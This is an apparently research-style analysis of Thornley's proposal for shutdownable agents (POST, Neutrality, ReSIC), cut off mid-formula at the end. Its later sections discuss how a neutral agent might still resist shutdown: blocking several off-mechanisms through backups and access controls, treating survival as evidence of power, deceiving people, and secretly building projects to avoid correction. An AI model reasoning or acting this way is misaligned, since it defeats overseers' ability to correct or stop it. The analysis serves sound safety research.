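### Lotteries with some lengths in common

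The agent's lack of preference is more surprising when the lotteries' possible lengths of life partly overlap. Suppose one lottery gives $3 in a short life for certain, and the other gives a two-thirds chance of $2 in a short life and a one-third chance of $5 in a long life. Two-thirds of the time, the agent prefers what it gets from the first lottery, and otherwise it has no preference, so one might expect it to prefer the first lottery overall.

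Thornley uses two more conditions to show that it does not. Acyclicity rules out preferences that run in a circle, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Non-Arbitrariness concerns prospects. A prospect is a lottery that also specifies which life results in each state of nature, meaning each way the world might be for all the agent knows.

Non-Arbitrariness applies if the agent has a preference between any part-shared-length lotteries at all. There must then be some ε greater than zero such that the agent prefers prospect P to prospect Q whenever two things are true:

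- It prefers the life P gives to the life Q gives in states with a combined probability of at least 1 − ε.
- In no state does it prefer the life Q gives.

The idea is that if the agent has preferences between any part-shared-length lotteries, it should have them between such prospects.

Suppose the agent has a preference of this kind and, for simplicity, that ε is greater than one third. The table shows six prospects over three equally likely states. "Short" means length 1 and "long" means length 2.

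| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

In states 1 and 2, A gives a short life with $3 and B gives a short life with $2, so the agent prefers A's life. In state 3, the two lives differ in length, so it has no preference between them. The agent therefore prefers A's life with a probability of two thirds and never prefers B's, so by Non-Arbitrariness it prefers A to B.

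The other steps work in the same way:

- It prefers B to C because B is better in states 1 and 3.
- It prefers C to D because C is better in states 2 and 3.
- It prefers D to E because D is better in states 2 and 3.
- It prefers E to F because E is better in states 1 and 3.
- It prefers F to A because F is better in states 1 and 2.

These preferences form a cycle, which Acyclicity forbids. So the agent cannot have a preference between any part-shared-length lotteries. Together with the result for different-length lotteries, this establishes POSL.

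The steps from B to C and from E to F compare same-length lotteries, and POSL lets the agent keep those preferences. Each of the other four steps compares a prospect with only one possible length to a prospect with both. POSL removes the preference at those four steps, which breaks the circle.

Thornley notes that adding more states and trajectories gives a similar circle for any ε, however small. With 100 equally likely states, for example, the same pattern produces a circle of 200 prospects in which each is better than the next in 99 states out of 100. In the first step of this circle, the agent compares $100 in a short life for certain with a 99% chance of $99 in a short life and a 1% chance of $199 in a long one. POSL implies that the agent chooses between these at random.

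Non-Arbitrariness is the least secure of the three bridging conditions. An agent with just one odd preference between two part-shared-length lotteries would violate it without choosing in a circle. The proof shows that an agent cannot have such preferences as a general policy. Ruling out isolated ones requires the further assumption that a competent agent's preferences would not be so patchy.

### When an agent will pay to change the odds

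The next stage uses a condition that Thornley calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. He introduces it with another ice cream shop example. The shop is giving away an ice cream, and a wheel decides the flavour. The customer has no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel. The server offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of the customer's choice for a dollar, though every flavour will remain possible.

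Thornley claims that the customer will refuse to pay. The customer would have no more reason to accept if the dollar were due only when one particular flavour came up, or if the deal made one of the flavours blander instead of charging a dollar. This holds whether the customer is indifferent between the flavours or has preferential gaps between them.

The precise version compares two lotteries, X and Y. X yields one of several smaller lotteries, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, with certain probabilities. Y yields one of *Y*₁ to *Y*ₙ, perhaps with different probabilities. All these probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The agent prefers X to Y if:

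- it lacks a preference between any two of *X*₁ to *X*ₙ;
- it weakly prefers each *X*ᵢ to the corresponding *Y*ᵢ, meaning that it prefers *X*ᵢ or is indifferent; and
- it prefers at least one *X*ᵢ to the corresponding *Y*ᵢ.

In the shop, *X* is the free spin and *Y* is the spin after a bribe. Each *X*ᵢ is a flavour, and each *Y*ᵢ is the same flavour minus a dollar. The bribe changes the probabilities, but each *Y*ᵢ is worse than the corresponding *X*ᵢ.

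Thornley gives two further reasons to expect this of competent agents. One is consistency. Suppose that on Mondays the customer can either pick a flavour or spin the wheel, and on Tuesdays must spin but can pay to bias the wheel. It would be strange for the customer to spin happily on Monday and pay on Tuesday, because someone who doesn't think the flavours are worth choosing between has no reason to pay for influence over which one they get.

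The other reason concerns training. An agent that fetches coffee may pick at random between two identical cups, and its user will not mind. If a barista is about to hand over one cup at random and the agent pays to make it the right-hand one, it wastes the user's money, so training will discourage the payment. Thornley argues more generally that if a trained agent chooses at random between two options, the user probably has no preference between them either, and so would not want the agent to pay to shift the odds.

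The generalisation is weakest for choices between short and long lives. Under Thornley's proposal, developers teach the agent to choose at random between lengths, even though users will often care which one they get. A user would usually rather have $100 from a long life than $1 from a short one, and would be glad if the agent spent a few cents to make the long life more likely. Training that rewarded only the user's profit would therefore encourage the agent to pay to make one length more likely. The argument from consistency still holds, because an agent would be as strange as the customer if it picked randomly between a short and a long life when it could simply choose, but paid for a better chance of the long one when it could not.

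### The proof of Neutrality

Informally, a neutral agent never pays a cost merely to shift probability from one trajectory-length to another. More precisely, it always chooses lottery X over lottery Y if:

- X and Y are same-length lotteries;
- given each possible length, the agent weakly prefers X to Y; and
- given at least one possible length, it prefers X to Y.

"Given a length" means supposing that the agent's life turns out to have that length. In the proof, Thornley divides each lottery according to the lengths it makes possible:

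1. Take any two lotteries X and Y that meet the conditions. If only one length is possible, the agent prefers X to Y by assumption, so suppose that there are at least two.
2. Let *X*₁ be what X yields given the shortest possible length, *X*₂ what it yields given the next shortest, and so on. Define *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and the rest in the same way. Because X and Y are same-length lotteries, each *X*ᵢ has a counterpart *Y*ᵢ.
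3. X is then a mixture of the *X*ᵢ, and the probability of each is the probability of that length under X. The same is true of Y and the *Y*ᵢ. Each of these probabilities is above 0 and below 1.
4. Any two of the *X*ᵢ are different-length lotteries, so by POSL the agent lacks a preference between them.
5. By assumption, the agent weakly prefers each *X*ᵢ to *Y*ᵢ, and prefers at least one.
6. The costly-shifts condition therefore applies, and the agent prefers X to Y. Since a preference is a matter of reliable choice, the agent always chooses X.

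For example, suppose X gives a 70% chance of a short life with $4 and a 30% chance of a long life with $6. Y gives a 20% chance of a short life with $3 and an 80% chance of a long life with $6. On average, X yields $4.60 and Y $5.40, so an agent that maximised expected money would choose Y. A neutral agent always chooses X, because X is better given a short life and just as good given a long one. Choosing Y would mean giving up a dollar in the short life only to make the long life more likely.

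If the long life under Y brought in $7, Neutrality would not apply, because Y would be better given a long life and worse given a short one. Some other condition would have to determine the choice.

In his earlier post, Thornley called a similar condition Timestep Dominance and treated it as a separate principle that developers would train alongside POST. Deriving the condition instead reduces what developers need to train, provided that competent agents satisfy the costly-shifts condition without being taught to.

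### A flaw in the costly-shifts condition

Thornley's wording of the costly-shifts condition in the January 2026 version of his paper is too broad. The condition applies to any smaller lotteries between which the agent lacks a preference, including those with some lengths in common, and in those cases it can contradict Neutrality.

Three lotteries that Thornley uses to show that neutral agents violate Independence also reveal this problem. The numbers are dollars earned at each timestep, and the agent maximises expected money among lives of a given length:

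- X gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8 and ⟨1, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2.
- Y gives ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2 and ⟨0, 5, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8.
- Z gives ⟨1, 0, shutdown⟩ for certain.

X and Y both yield $1 given the shorter length, but given the longer length, X yields $6 and Y yields $5, so by Neutrality the agent prefers X to Y. X and Z are part-shared-length lotteries, so by POSL the agent has no preference between them.

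The agent now chooses between an even chance of X or Z and an even chance of Y or Z. It lacks a preference between X and Z, prefers X to Y, and is indifferent between Z and Z. The costly-shifts condition therefore implies that it prefers the even chance of X or Z.

However, Neutrality implies that the agent prefers the mixture with Y. Both mixtures yield $1 given the shorter length. Given the longer length, the mixture with X has a one-in-six chance of $6 and otherwise yields $1, for an average of about $1.83. The mixture with Y has a four-in-nine chance of $5 and otherwise yields $1, for an average of about $2.78. The agent would have to choose each mixture over the other every time, which is impossible.

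The contradiction arises because Z can also lead to the longer life, so mixing it in changes how good the longer life is on average, by a different amount in each case. A narrower condition avoids this by covering only smaller lotteries that have no lengths in common. The proof of Neutrality still works because it divides lotteries by length, so the parts never overlap. The ice cream example supports the narrower condition equally well, since each scoop has only one flavour.

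The narrower condition is also consistent with POSL. An agent satisfies both if it compares same-length lotteries by adding up the expected money given each length, and has no preference between any other lotteries. So the flaw affects how Thornley states the assumption but not his conclusion.

In unpublished work that Thornley describes in a footnote, Sami Petersen derives Neutrality without the costly-shifts condition. The derivation instead uses Comparability Class Dominance, which is roughly the condition that an agent prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X given each comparability class and prefers X given at least one. A trajectory's comparability class contains every trajectory except those separated from it by a preferential gap.

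If an agent satisfies POST and has no gaps between lives of the same length, the lives of each length form their own class. Comparability Class Dominance then amounts to Neutrality. This derivation is more direct, and the contradiction does not arise because the classes do not overlap. But it assumes something closer to the conclusion. It is also less straightforward if the agent has gaps between some lives of the same length, because the classes then no longer match the lengths.

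### Whether the reasoning is fallacious

Neutrality resembles a known style of bad argument. Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who argues that they will either go to jail for not paying taxes or they won't, and that they should keep the money because they would be better off with it in both cases. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, Thorstad argues, an agent that does as well as it can for each possible length of its life ignores that it could make its life longer and achieve more.

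Thornley discusses a similar case from the decision theorist James Joyce. A shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you would rather not have paid. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely.

Thornley replies that this conclusion depends on a further preference. You would rather lose $10 and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a smashed one. A POST-agent has no such preference between giving something up to run longer and giving up nothing but being shut down earlier. It can therefore know that its choice affects how long it will run and still have no reason to give anything up to run longer.

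This answers the charge that the agent reasons badly from its own preferences. It doesn't answer Thorstad's objection that a neutral agent would be less useful, since the user may well prefer the longer life and lose money because the agent doesn't.

### Whether every length is always possible

Neutrality applies only to same-length lotteries. If an agent were certain that resisting shutdown would give it a long life and allowing shutdown a short one, it would be choosing between different lengths. Under POST, it would choose at random, so it would sometimes resist shutdown, even if it had to give something up to do so.

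Thornley argues that competent agents will never be in this position because they will always give some probability to every length that any of their actions makes possible. Suppose that an agent gives zero probability to length *l* conditional on some action, and then takes that action. This agent would not be competent, because if it updates its probabilities by conditionalization, no evidence could ever lead it to give *l* any probability again. It would also have no reason to refuse a bet in which it loses everything if the length is *l* and wins nothing otherwise.

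The argument makes a good case against absolute certainty, but it assumes an ideal agent. Neth points out in discussing the off-switch game that exact conditionalization is computationally intractable, and that applies here too. A realistic agent may not update as Thornley assumes, so it might recover from a probability of zero. Until it did, the argument about bets would still apply to it. A more practical worry is that an agent could round very small probabilities down to zero. Such an agent might be competent at almost everything and still treat some attempts to resist shutdown as certain to succeed, so designers would have to check for this.

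Giving every length some probability also makes Neutrality easier to avoid, because the condition treats a length with a one-in-a-billion chance the same as one with an even chance. If the agent expects lottery X to be better than Y given every likely length, but slightly worse given one extremely unlikely length, Neutrality no longer requires it to choose X.

### Whether POST is an empty requirement

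If competent agents only choose between same-length lotteries, they never face the choices that the second clause of POST describes. An online commenter on the proposal suggested that one might then assume, without loss of generality, that every competent agent satisfies POST. If so, POST would not distinguish safe agents from dangerous ones.

The suggestion confuses probabilities with preferences. Thornley's claim about same-length lotteries concerns the probabilities an agent assigns to different lengths. An agent could assign every length some probability under every action and still be disposed to choose a long life with $2 over a short life with $1 if it could have either for certain. That agent violates POST, even if nobody ever offers it the choice.

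The objector could reply that Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so it is odd to appeal to a choice that a competent agent can never face. But even if POST is simply assumed, it excludes some agents when combined with the costly-shifts condition. The agent that chose an average of $5.40 over $4.60 gave up a dollar in the short life for a better chance of the long one. If it had no preference between short and long lives, it would be paying to shift probability between outcomes when it preferred neither, which the costly-shifts condition rules out. So this agent cannot satisfy both conditions, which together distinguish it from a neutral agent.

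POST alone hardly limits what a competent agent does after training. An agent could satisfy it, violate the costly-shifts condition, and behave exactly like one that maximises expected money. The argument therefore depends mostly on that condition, which assumes that an agent will not give anything up to move between outcomes when it has no preference between them.

Thornley accepts that the role of the gaps is indirect. If an agent satisfies the stronger condition Neutrality+, its preferences over same-length lotteries are complete, so its gaps would never show in the choices it faces in deployment. He still thinks the gaps are vital because of how the agent acquires them. During training, developers present it with choices between different lengths and teach it to choose at random. The resulting lack of preference is supposed to carry over to choices under uncertainty and lead the agent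 to ignore how likely each length is.

By Thornley's own argument, an agent competent enough never to be certain how long it will run before shutdown cannot face a choice between different-length lotteries, even in training. Developers would have to teach it earlier, while it still treats each action as leading to a definite length, or use choices in which each length is only nearly certain.

Developers can train an agent to violate Neutrality if they reward it for choosing at random when each option makes a particular length of life nearly certain. Suppose one option gives a 99% chance of a short life, the other gives a 99% chance of a long life, and the first is slightly better given either length. These are same-length lotteries, and a neutral agent would always choose the first.

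## Checking whether a neutral agent resists shutdown

A neutral agent won't give something up merely to run longer, but resisting shutdown can change more than how long it runs. To check whether such an agent would resist in a given situation, a designer can follow these steps:

1. List the agent's options, and mark each one as a way of resisting shutdown or a way of allowing it.
2. For each option, work out which trajectory-lengths are possible and how well the agent expects to do given each.
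3. Take one way of resisting, and look for a way of allowing that the agent likes at least as much given every length and more given at least one.
4. Repeat the search for every other way of resisting.

If every search succeeds, the situation meets the condition that Thornley calls Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC). Different ways of resisting may lose to different ways of allowing shutdown. The two options in each pair must also be same-length lotteries, and Thornley expects this to hold for any choice that a competent agent faces.

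The comparison uses the agent's own beliefs and preferences, which designers cannot read directly. An online critic raised this as a difficulty for Timestep Dominance, the earlier version of Neutrality. Thornley replied that designers only need to know whether the agent believes that an option would use up resources and do nothing except change when it shuts down. A capable agent will usually be right about that.

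### An agent that wants paperclips

Suppose developers have made an agent neutral but failed to give it a good goal, so it cares only about making paperclips. It realises that people want to shut it down. In Thornley's example, if the agent resists, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first timestep but raises its chance of a second productive timestep from 10% to 90%.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
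| Life of length 1 | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 0 paperclips |
| Life of length 2 | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |
| Expected total | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing it yields 1.2. A neutral agent always allows shutdown, because allowing it yields more paperclips at each lifespan. Given the shorter life, it gets 1 paperclip instead of 0, and given the longer life, it gets 3 instead of 2.

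The neutral agent allows shutdown however small the loss from resisting. Even if resisting lost it only a thousandth of a paperclip, allowing would still be better given each length. The maximiser would resist unless it lost more than 1.6 paperclips by doing so, which is more than it can make at the first timestep. Neutrality therefore avoids the problem raised by the Third Theorem, that designers would have to keep increasing the loss from resisting as their agents became more patient.

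Neutrality rules out resisting shutdown only if resisting has some cost. If resisting were free, resisting and not resisting would be equally good given each length, so the agent might choose at random and sometimes resist.

### The proof for any number of options

Neutrality settles the choice between Allow and Resist when the agent has only those two options. Most agents have many more, and the definition of preference covers only choices between two. Thornley extends it with a condition called Maximality, which has two parts:

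- The agent never chooses an option if it prefers some other available option.
- It chooses at random among the options that remain.

The proof then takes four steps:

1. Take any situation in which ReSIC is true, and any way of resisting, R.
2. By ReSIC, the agent has some way of allowing shutdown, A, that has the same possible lengths as R, is at least as good given each length, and is better given at least one.
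3. By Neutrality, the agent always chooses A over R when it has only those two options, so it prefers A to R.
4. By Maximality, it never chooses R when A is available, whatever else it could do.

R could be any way of resisting, so the agent never resists. It may choose an option it prefers to A, but that option cannot be a way of resisting.

Thornley notes that the same reasoning applies to seeking shutdown. If every way of seeking shutdown is costly in the same sense, the agent never seeks it. His definition of the shutdown problem also requires this.

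The proof applies only when its conditions hold. *Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice* (Cullen et al., 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, describes Neutrality more cautiously, as theorized to keep agents from resisting shutdown. Whether it does so in practice depends largely on how often ReSIC is true.

### Why the higher expected total does not count

The neutral agent allows shutdown because doing so is better however long its life turns out to be. This kind of reasoning fails in Joyce's windshield case, but the arithmetic in the paperclip example shows why it works here.

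By resisting, the agent gives up one paperclip but raises the probability of the long life by 80 percentage points. The long life has two more paperclips than the short one, both from the second timestep, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Subtracting the lost paperclip leaves 0.6, the difference between 1.8 and 1.2.

But the 1.6 is a gain only for an agent that prefers the longer life with two paperclips to the shorter life with one. An agent with POST has no such preference, so it has no gain to offset the lost paperclip.

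### How often resisting is costly

Thornley thinks ReSIC is true in almost all situations, because resisting shutdown uses time, energy or computing power that the agent can seldom also spend directly on its goal. If the agent spent those resources on its goal instead, it could do better given some trajectory length and at least as well given every other length.

It is hard to dispute that resisting shutdown uses resources. It is less obvious that the agent could do at least as well at every trajectory length by allowing shutdown. A tiny loss from resisting can be enough to make allowing shutdown the better option at every length, but not if resisting has even a tiny net benefit at one of them.

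Neutrality doesn't determine the agent's choice when neither option is at least as good as the other for every length of time the agent might run. An agent that satisfies the stronger condition Neutrality+ then adds up its expected utilities given each length, and the total may be higher for resisting. ReSIC can fail because the agent's ordinary work happens to obstruct shutdown, or because resisting raises the agent's expected utility given some particular length.

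### Resistance by accident

In Thornley's Paperclip Factory case, an agent builds a factory in the most convenient place for making paperclips, which happens to be on top of the only button that shuts the agent down. All the agent's resources are already going into paperclips. Any other site would yield fewer paperclips, so ReSIC is false if building the factory there counts as resisting.

Thornley thinks this kind of resistance is easy to prevent because the agent isn't trying to block the button. If the button were somewhere else, the agent would leave it alone. Designers can therefore provide several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

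This works well if the obstructions are independent. If the agent's work had a 1% chance of blocking each of three mechanisms, it would block all three only one time in a million. But some ordinary precautions could block several mechanisms at once. An agent might keep backup copies in case hardware fails, a separate power supply in case of blackouts, and strict access controls against thieves. Each would help it make paperclips, but together they could make it very hard to switch off. Designers would have to test their shutdown mechanisms against such precautions as well as against chance failures.

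The online critic of Timestep Dominance argued that deception is another way a neutral agent could resist shutdown. An agent might deceive people because doing so helps with its work, which could also make them less likely to shut it down. The critic thought it misleading to call such resistance incidental. Moving the button wouldn't prevent it, because the deception influences the people who decide whether to press the button.

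### Survival as evidence of power

Thornley credits Christian Tarsney and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with suggesting another kind of exception. Thornley calls his version Evidence of Power. The options are the same as before, except that an agent that resists and survives expects to make 10 paperclips at the second timestep instead of 2, because it takes its survival as a sign that it is powerful.

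Allowing shutdown is still better given the shorter life, with 1 paperclip rather than 0. But resisting is now better given the longer life, with 10 paperclips rather than 3, so Neutrality no longer rules out resisting. If a paperclip counts equally at both lengths, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ adds the paperclips across the two lengths, getting 10 for resisting (0 + 10) and 4 for allowing (1 + 3), so it always resists.

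An invented example shows how survival can have this effect without making the agent any stronger. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent makes 10 paperclips at the second timestep, and a weak one makes 2. If it resists, a strong agent survives 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. An agent that resists and survives is therefore 90% likely to be strong, and expects to make 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 paperclips.

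Suppose that if the agent allows shutdown, people leave it running 10% of the time, whether it is strong or weak. Its survival is then no evidence of strength, and it expects to make 6 paperclips at the second timestep. With the one from the first timestep, it expects a total of 7 given the longer life, compared with 9.2 if it resists. The agent need not believe that resisting causes it to make more paperclips, so the problem also arises for agents that consider only the effects of their actions.

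Thornley gives several reasons to expect little trouble from such cases. One is that surviving after allowing shutdown can be good news too, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. In the invented example, allowing would be better given either length if this good news raised the expected output at the second timestep from 6 to more than 8.2. Thornley expects this usually to be the larger effect, because agents will be less certain about people than about their own power. That is plausible for an agent that knows its abilities well. But an agent might also survive because people weren't paying attention or the button was broken, and neither would suggest that they approved of its plans.

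He also argues that an agent looking for such evidence would resist only feebly, because surviving after a feeble attempt is stronger evidence of power. He adds an option in which the agent uses few resources to resist and expects 11 paperclips at the second timestep if it survives. This option is at least as good as the attempt that uses more resources if the agent has the shorter life, and better if it has the longer one, so Neutrality and Maximality rule out the attempt that uses more. The feeble attempt gives the agent a 10.01% chance of reaching the second timestep, barely more than the 10% it would have if it allowed shutdown.

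The direction of this argument seems right. Success can be striking evidence of power only if such attempts fail fairly often. If the agent survives 90% of the time, learning that it survived can raise its estimate of its output by at most a ninth. Evidence alone could therefore hardly produce the jump from 2 paperclips to 10 in Thornley's original case, unless surviving after allowing shutdown were also strong evidence of weakness.

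But they needn't fail as often as Thornley suggests. Suppose the agent in the invented example can also resist in a way that uses fewer paperclips than the original attempt. It uses half a paperclip and succeeds 50% of the time if the agent is strong and 1% if it is weak. An agent that survives this attempt is about 98% likely to be strong. A neutral agent favours this attempt over the original one, and its chance of survival falls from 50% to 25.5%, which is still much higher than the 10% chance if it allows shutdown.

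If an attempt to resist shutdown adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to an agent's chance of survival, its survival would usually be poor evidence of its power. For example, if people would still leave the agent running 10% of the time, nearly every survival would be due to them. An attempt that takes little effort can still be effective, since a capable agent might disable a shutdown mechanism with a single command.

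Thornley adds that these effects shrink as the agent becomes more certain about its own power and about what people will do, whereas resisting always costs something. Experience should settle many of these uncertainties, but an agent that has never resisted may remain unsure how well it could, and a new situation can make it uncertain again. ReSIC holds only when the remaining benefit is no larger than the cost at that length.

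Finally, people can make resisting less attractive. Thornley suggests training the agent to dislike resisting, which would help even if the dislike were weak and patchy, or pledging not to trade with agents that resist. A penalty must reduce what the agent gets given the length of life at which resisting looks attractive. Refusing to trade with the agent might therefore deter it, but threatening to shut it down wouldn't, because a neutral agent doesn't care about the change in the odds of shutdown. In the invented example, the attempt that gives up fewer paperclips beats allowing shutdown by about 3.3 paperclips given the longer life, so a penalty worth less than that would not make ReSIC true.

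### Whether the remaining resistance would be easy to notice

Thornley concludes that neutral agents will resist shutdown only by accident or openly and with little effort, so people can notice the resistance and shut them down. Hiding it would take effort, and a neutral agent won't make that effort just to run longer.

The online critic replied that hiding a plan can have benefits besides avoiding shutdown, because people who discover it may also try to stop the plan itself. The critic's example was an agent that secretly builds a successor, but the problem also arises for ordinary projects.

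Suppose an agent can build a second factory openly or in secret. It makes 2 paperclips at the first timestep if it builds openly and 1 if it builds in secret. The factory will make 10 paperclips at the second timestep if the agent is still running and nobody has dismantled the factory. People who see an open construction site will probably shut the agent down. If they don't, they will either accept the factory or dismantle it.

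If the agent has the shorter life, building openly yields 2 paperclips and building in secret yields 1. If it has the longer life, building in secret yields 11, while building openly yields 2 plus 10 times the probability that people accept the factory given that they have left the agent running. Building openly is therefore at least as good for both lengths only if that probability is at least 90%.

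In another online exchange, Thornley argued that this kind of secrecy is unlikely to be worthwhile. If people object to what an agent is doing and the agent isn't resisting shutdown, they will probably shut it down. That would make it rare for people to fight the factory and leave the agent running. But a neutral agent ignores how likely people are to shut it down and considers what they would do if they left it running, however rare that is.

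Thornley had a better answer for the critic: if the agent builds openly and nobody stops it, this suggests that people are willing to cooperate and are therefore more likely to accept the factory. The critic thought it unclear why people would leave an agent running after seeing it do something flagrantly bad, since they might approve or might have been too slow or unable to stop it. Thornley agreed that it is unclear how often these unlikely cases favour openness. The critic added that training would almost never include such cases, so developers would have trouble shaping what the agent expects in them.

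People often correct a system without switching it off, for instance by cancelling a payment or rejecting a piece of code. An agent that expects such correction has a reason to hide its plans even if it doesn't care when it shuts down, and hiding them may also delay its shutdown. Thornley's claim that resistance will be open is therefore most convincing when secrecy would only keep the agent running longer. Even then, someone has to be watching and able to act before the attempt succeeds.

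### Agents that value resisting for its own sake

Thornley places almost no restrictions on what a neutral agent may want from lives of equal length. The main exception is that the agent must not value resistance for its own sake, because resisting would then no longer be a sacrifice.

Suppose the paperclip agent values the act of resisting as much as two paperclips. Given the shorter life, resisting is worth 2 and allowing shutdown is worth 1. Given the longer life, resisting is worth 4 and allowing shutdown is worth 3. So ReSIC is false, and Neutrality requires the agent to resist. Teaching the agent not to care how long it runs would not help, because it values resisting for its own sake.

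One commenter worried that an agent might come to value resistance in itself from learning to get round obstacles, and then treat shutdown as another obstacle. Thornley accepted that such an agent would be a serious problem, but he expected that training it to be neutral would stop the habit from spreading to shutdown. He compared this to training a model to behave badly when it sees "2024" and well when it sees "2023", which confines the bad behaviour to one trigger.

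An agent may instead resist shutdown because it wants to finish its task. *ShutdownMod* includes task prioritisation among the reasons agents give for not complying with shutdown requests. If that is an agent's real reason, designers could help make ReSIC true by making resistance set back its task. If the agent values resistance itself, the setback would also have to outweigh that value. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so designers would also have to check whether it still resists when resisting doesn't help its task.

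## Making a neutral agent useful, and what that costs

Neutrality settles a choice only when one option is at least as good as the other for every length of time the agent might run, and few practical choices meet that condition. Thornley gives the example of Exploit or Invest, in which an agent wants as much money as possible in its user's bank account. Exploit brings in $1, all at the first timestep. Invest brings in $3, all at the second timestep, and only if the agent is still running. Whichever it chooses, there is a 1% chance that people shut the agent down after the first timestep.

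| | Total given a short life (1% chance) | Total given a long life (99% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | $1 | $1 |
| Invest | $0 | $3 |

Exploit is better given the short life and Invest is better given the long one, so Neutrality doesn't favour either. It allows the agent to give up money now for more later, as any agent must to do long projects, but doesn't require it to. Without further preferences, the agent would choose at random, although the user would nearly always be better off with Invest.

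Thornley fills the gap with a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For each option, an agent that satisfies it works out the expected utility given each possible length and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total, ignoring how likely each length is.

### Putting lives of different length on one scale

The agent's utilities need a common unit before they can be added together. Thornley begins with lotteries that have only one possible length. He assumes that the agent's preferences among these satisfy the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to show when an agent's choices fit the rule of maximising expected utility. The axioms are Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

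These axioms don't conflict with POST because they never compare lives of different length. But they go beyond POST by ruling out preferential gaps between equally long lives.

The result is a separate utility function for each length. Each function has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, like a temperature scale. The zeros don't affect the agent's choices, because it compares options with the same possible lengths and any constant cancels out. The units do, and the axioms don't determine whether an extra dollar in a short life counts for as much as an extra dollar in a long one.

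Thornley sets the units with a condition he calls the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Take two lotteries of length *l*, called *X*ₗ and *Y*ₗ, and two of length *m*, called *X*ₘ and *Y*ₘ. According to the Yardstick,

*u*ₗ(*X*ₗ) − *u*ₗ(*Y*ₗ) = *u*ₘ(*X*ₘ) − *u*ₘ(*Y*ₘ)

exactly when the agent is indifferent between an even chance of *X*ₗ or *Y*ₘ and an even chance of *Y*ₗ or *X*ₘ. In other words, two improvements are equally large if the agent doesn't mind which of them it has a half chance of getting.

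Designers can use this to choose the units themselves. Thornley's example has two lotteries:

- Early gives an even chance of a short life with $1 or a long life with nothing.
- Late gives an even chance of a short life with nothing or a long life with $1.

If the agent is indifferent between Early and Late, a dollar counts equally at both lengths. To produce this indifference, developers first train the agent to choose between the two at random. Random choice could also reflect a preferential gap, so they also train the agent to choose Early every time if the payment in the short life rises from $1 to $2, and to respond in the same way to every other improvement or loss. They only need to vary what the agent gets at a given length, because changing the odds of each length doesn't make a lottery better or worse for such an agent.

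Thornley also proves that each pair of lengths needs only one comparison of this kind, and that it doesn't matter which pair of lotteries the developers use. By the same reasoning, if developers have set the units for lengths 1 and 2, and for lengths 2 and 3, they have also set them for lengths 1 and 3. An agent that might run for up to a thousand timesteps therefore needs 999 comparisons instead of 499,500. That is still a lot of training, unless the agent generalises from a few examples.

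### Deriving Neutrality+

The derivation uses Neutrality, the Yardstick, Transitivity and a weak version of Independence. This version of Independence applies to two lotteries X and Y when each length is as probable under X as under Y. The agent must be indifferent between X and Y exactly when it is indifferent between them after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery Z. Thornley calls this condition Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, a name he also gave to a different condition in his 2024 theorems.

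Exploit or Invest is simple enough to show how the proof works. Suppose that a dollar counts equally at both lengths, and consider two more lotteries between Invest and Exploit:

| Lottery | Chance of the long life | Given a short life | Given a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 99% | $0 | $3 |
| Reduced | 50% | $0 | $2.50 |
| Rebalanced | 50% | $1 | $1.50 |
| Exploit | 99% | $1 | $1 |

1. By Neutrality, the agent prefers Invest to Reduced, because Invest is equally good given the short life and better given the long one.
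2. By the Yardstick, it is indifferent between Reduced and Rebalanced. They differ only in that a dollar has moved from the long life to the short one.
3. By Neutrality, it prefers Rebalanced to Exploit.
4. By Transitivity, it prefers Invest to Exploit.

The same method works for any lotteries X and Y with the same finite set of possible lengths, if X has the higher total utility. The agent starts with a lottery slightly worse than X and moves utility from one length to another until the result is at least as good as Y at every length. This is always possible because the starting lottery still has a higher total than Y. When there are more than two lengths, each move affects only two of them, and the weak version of Independence lets the agent treat the rest of the lottery as fixed.

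Thornley's statement of that condition needs a restriction, because it allows any lottery as Z. Suppose developers have made the agent indifferent between Early and Late, and Z is a long life with no money. The condition then requires the agent to be indifferent between an even chance of Early or Z and an even chance of Late or Z. In the mixture with Early, the agent gets $1 given the short life and nothing given the long one, for a total of 1. In the mixture with Late, it gets nothing given the short life and a one-in-three chance of $1 given the long one, for a total of about 0.33. The chance is one in three because mixing in Z makes the long life three times as likely as the short one without adding any money. Neutrality+ therefore requires the agent to choose the mixture with Early every time, which contradicts the condition from which Thornley derives Neutrality+.

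A narrower condition avoids the contradiction by requiring that Z either have no lengths in common with X and Y or give each length the same probability as they do. Thornley's proofs need only these two kinds of mixture, so Neutrality+ still follows. But he expects competent agents to satisfy the original condition without special training. A neutral agent cannot satisfy it in full, so it must learn to follow the condition for some mixtures and not others.

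### Acting as if the odds were fixed

An agent that maximises expected utility gives each option X the score

Σ Pr(*l* | X) × *u*ₗ(X),

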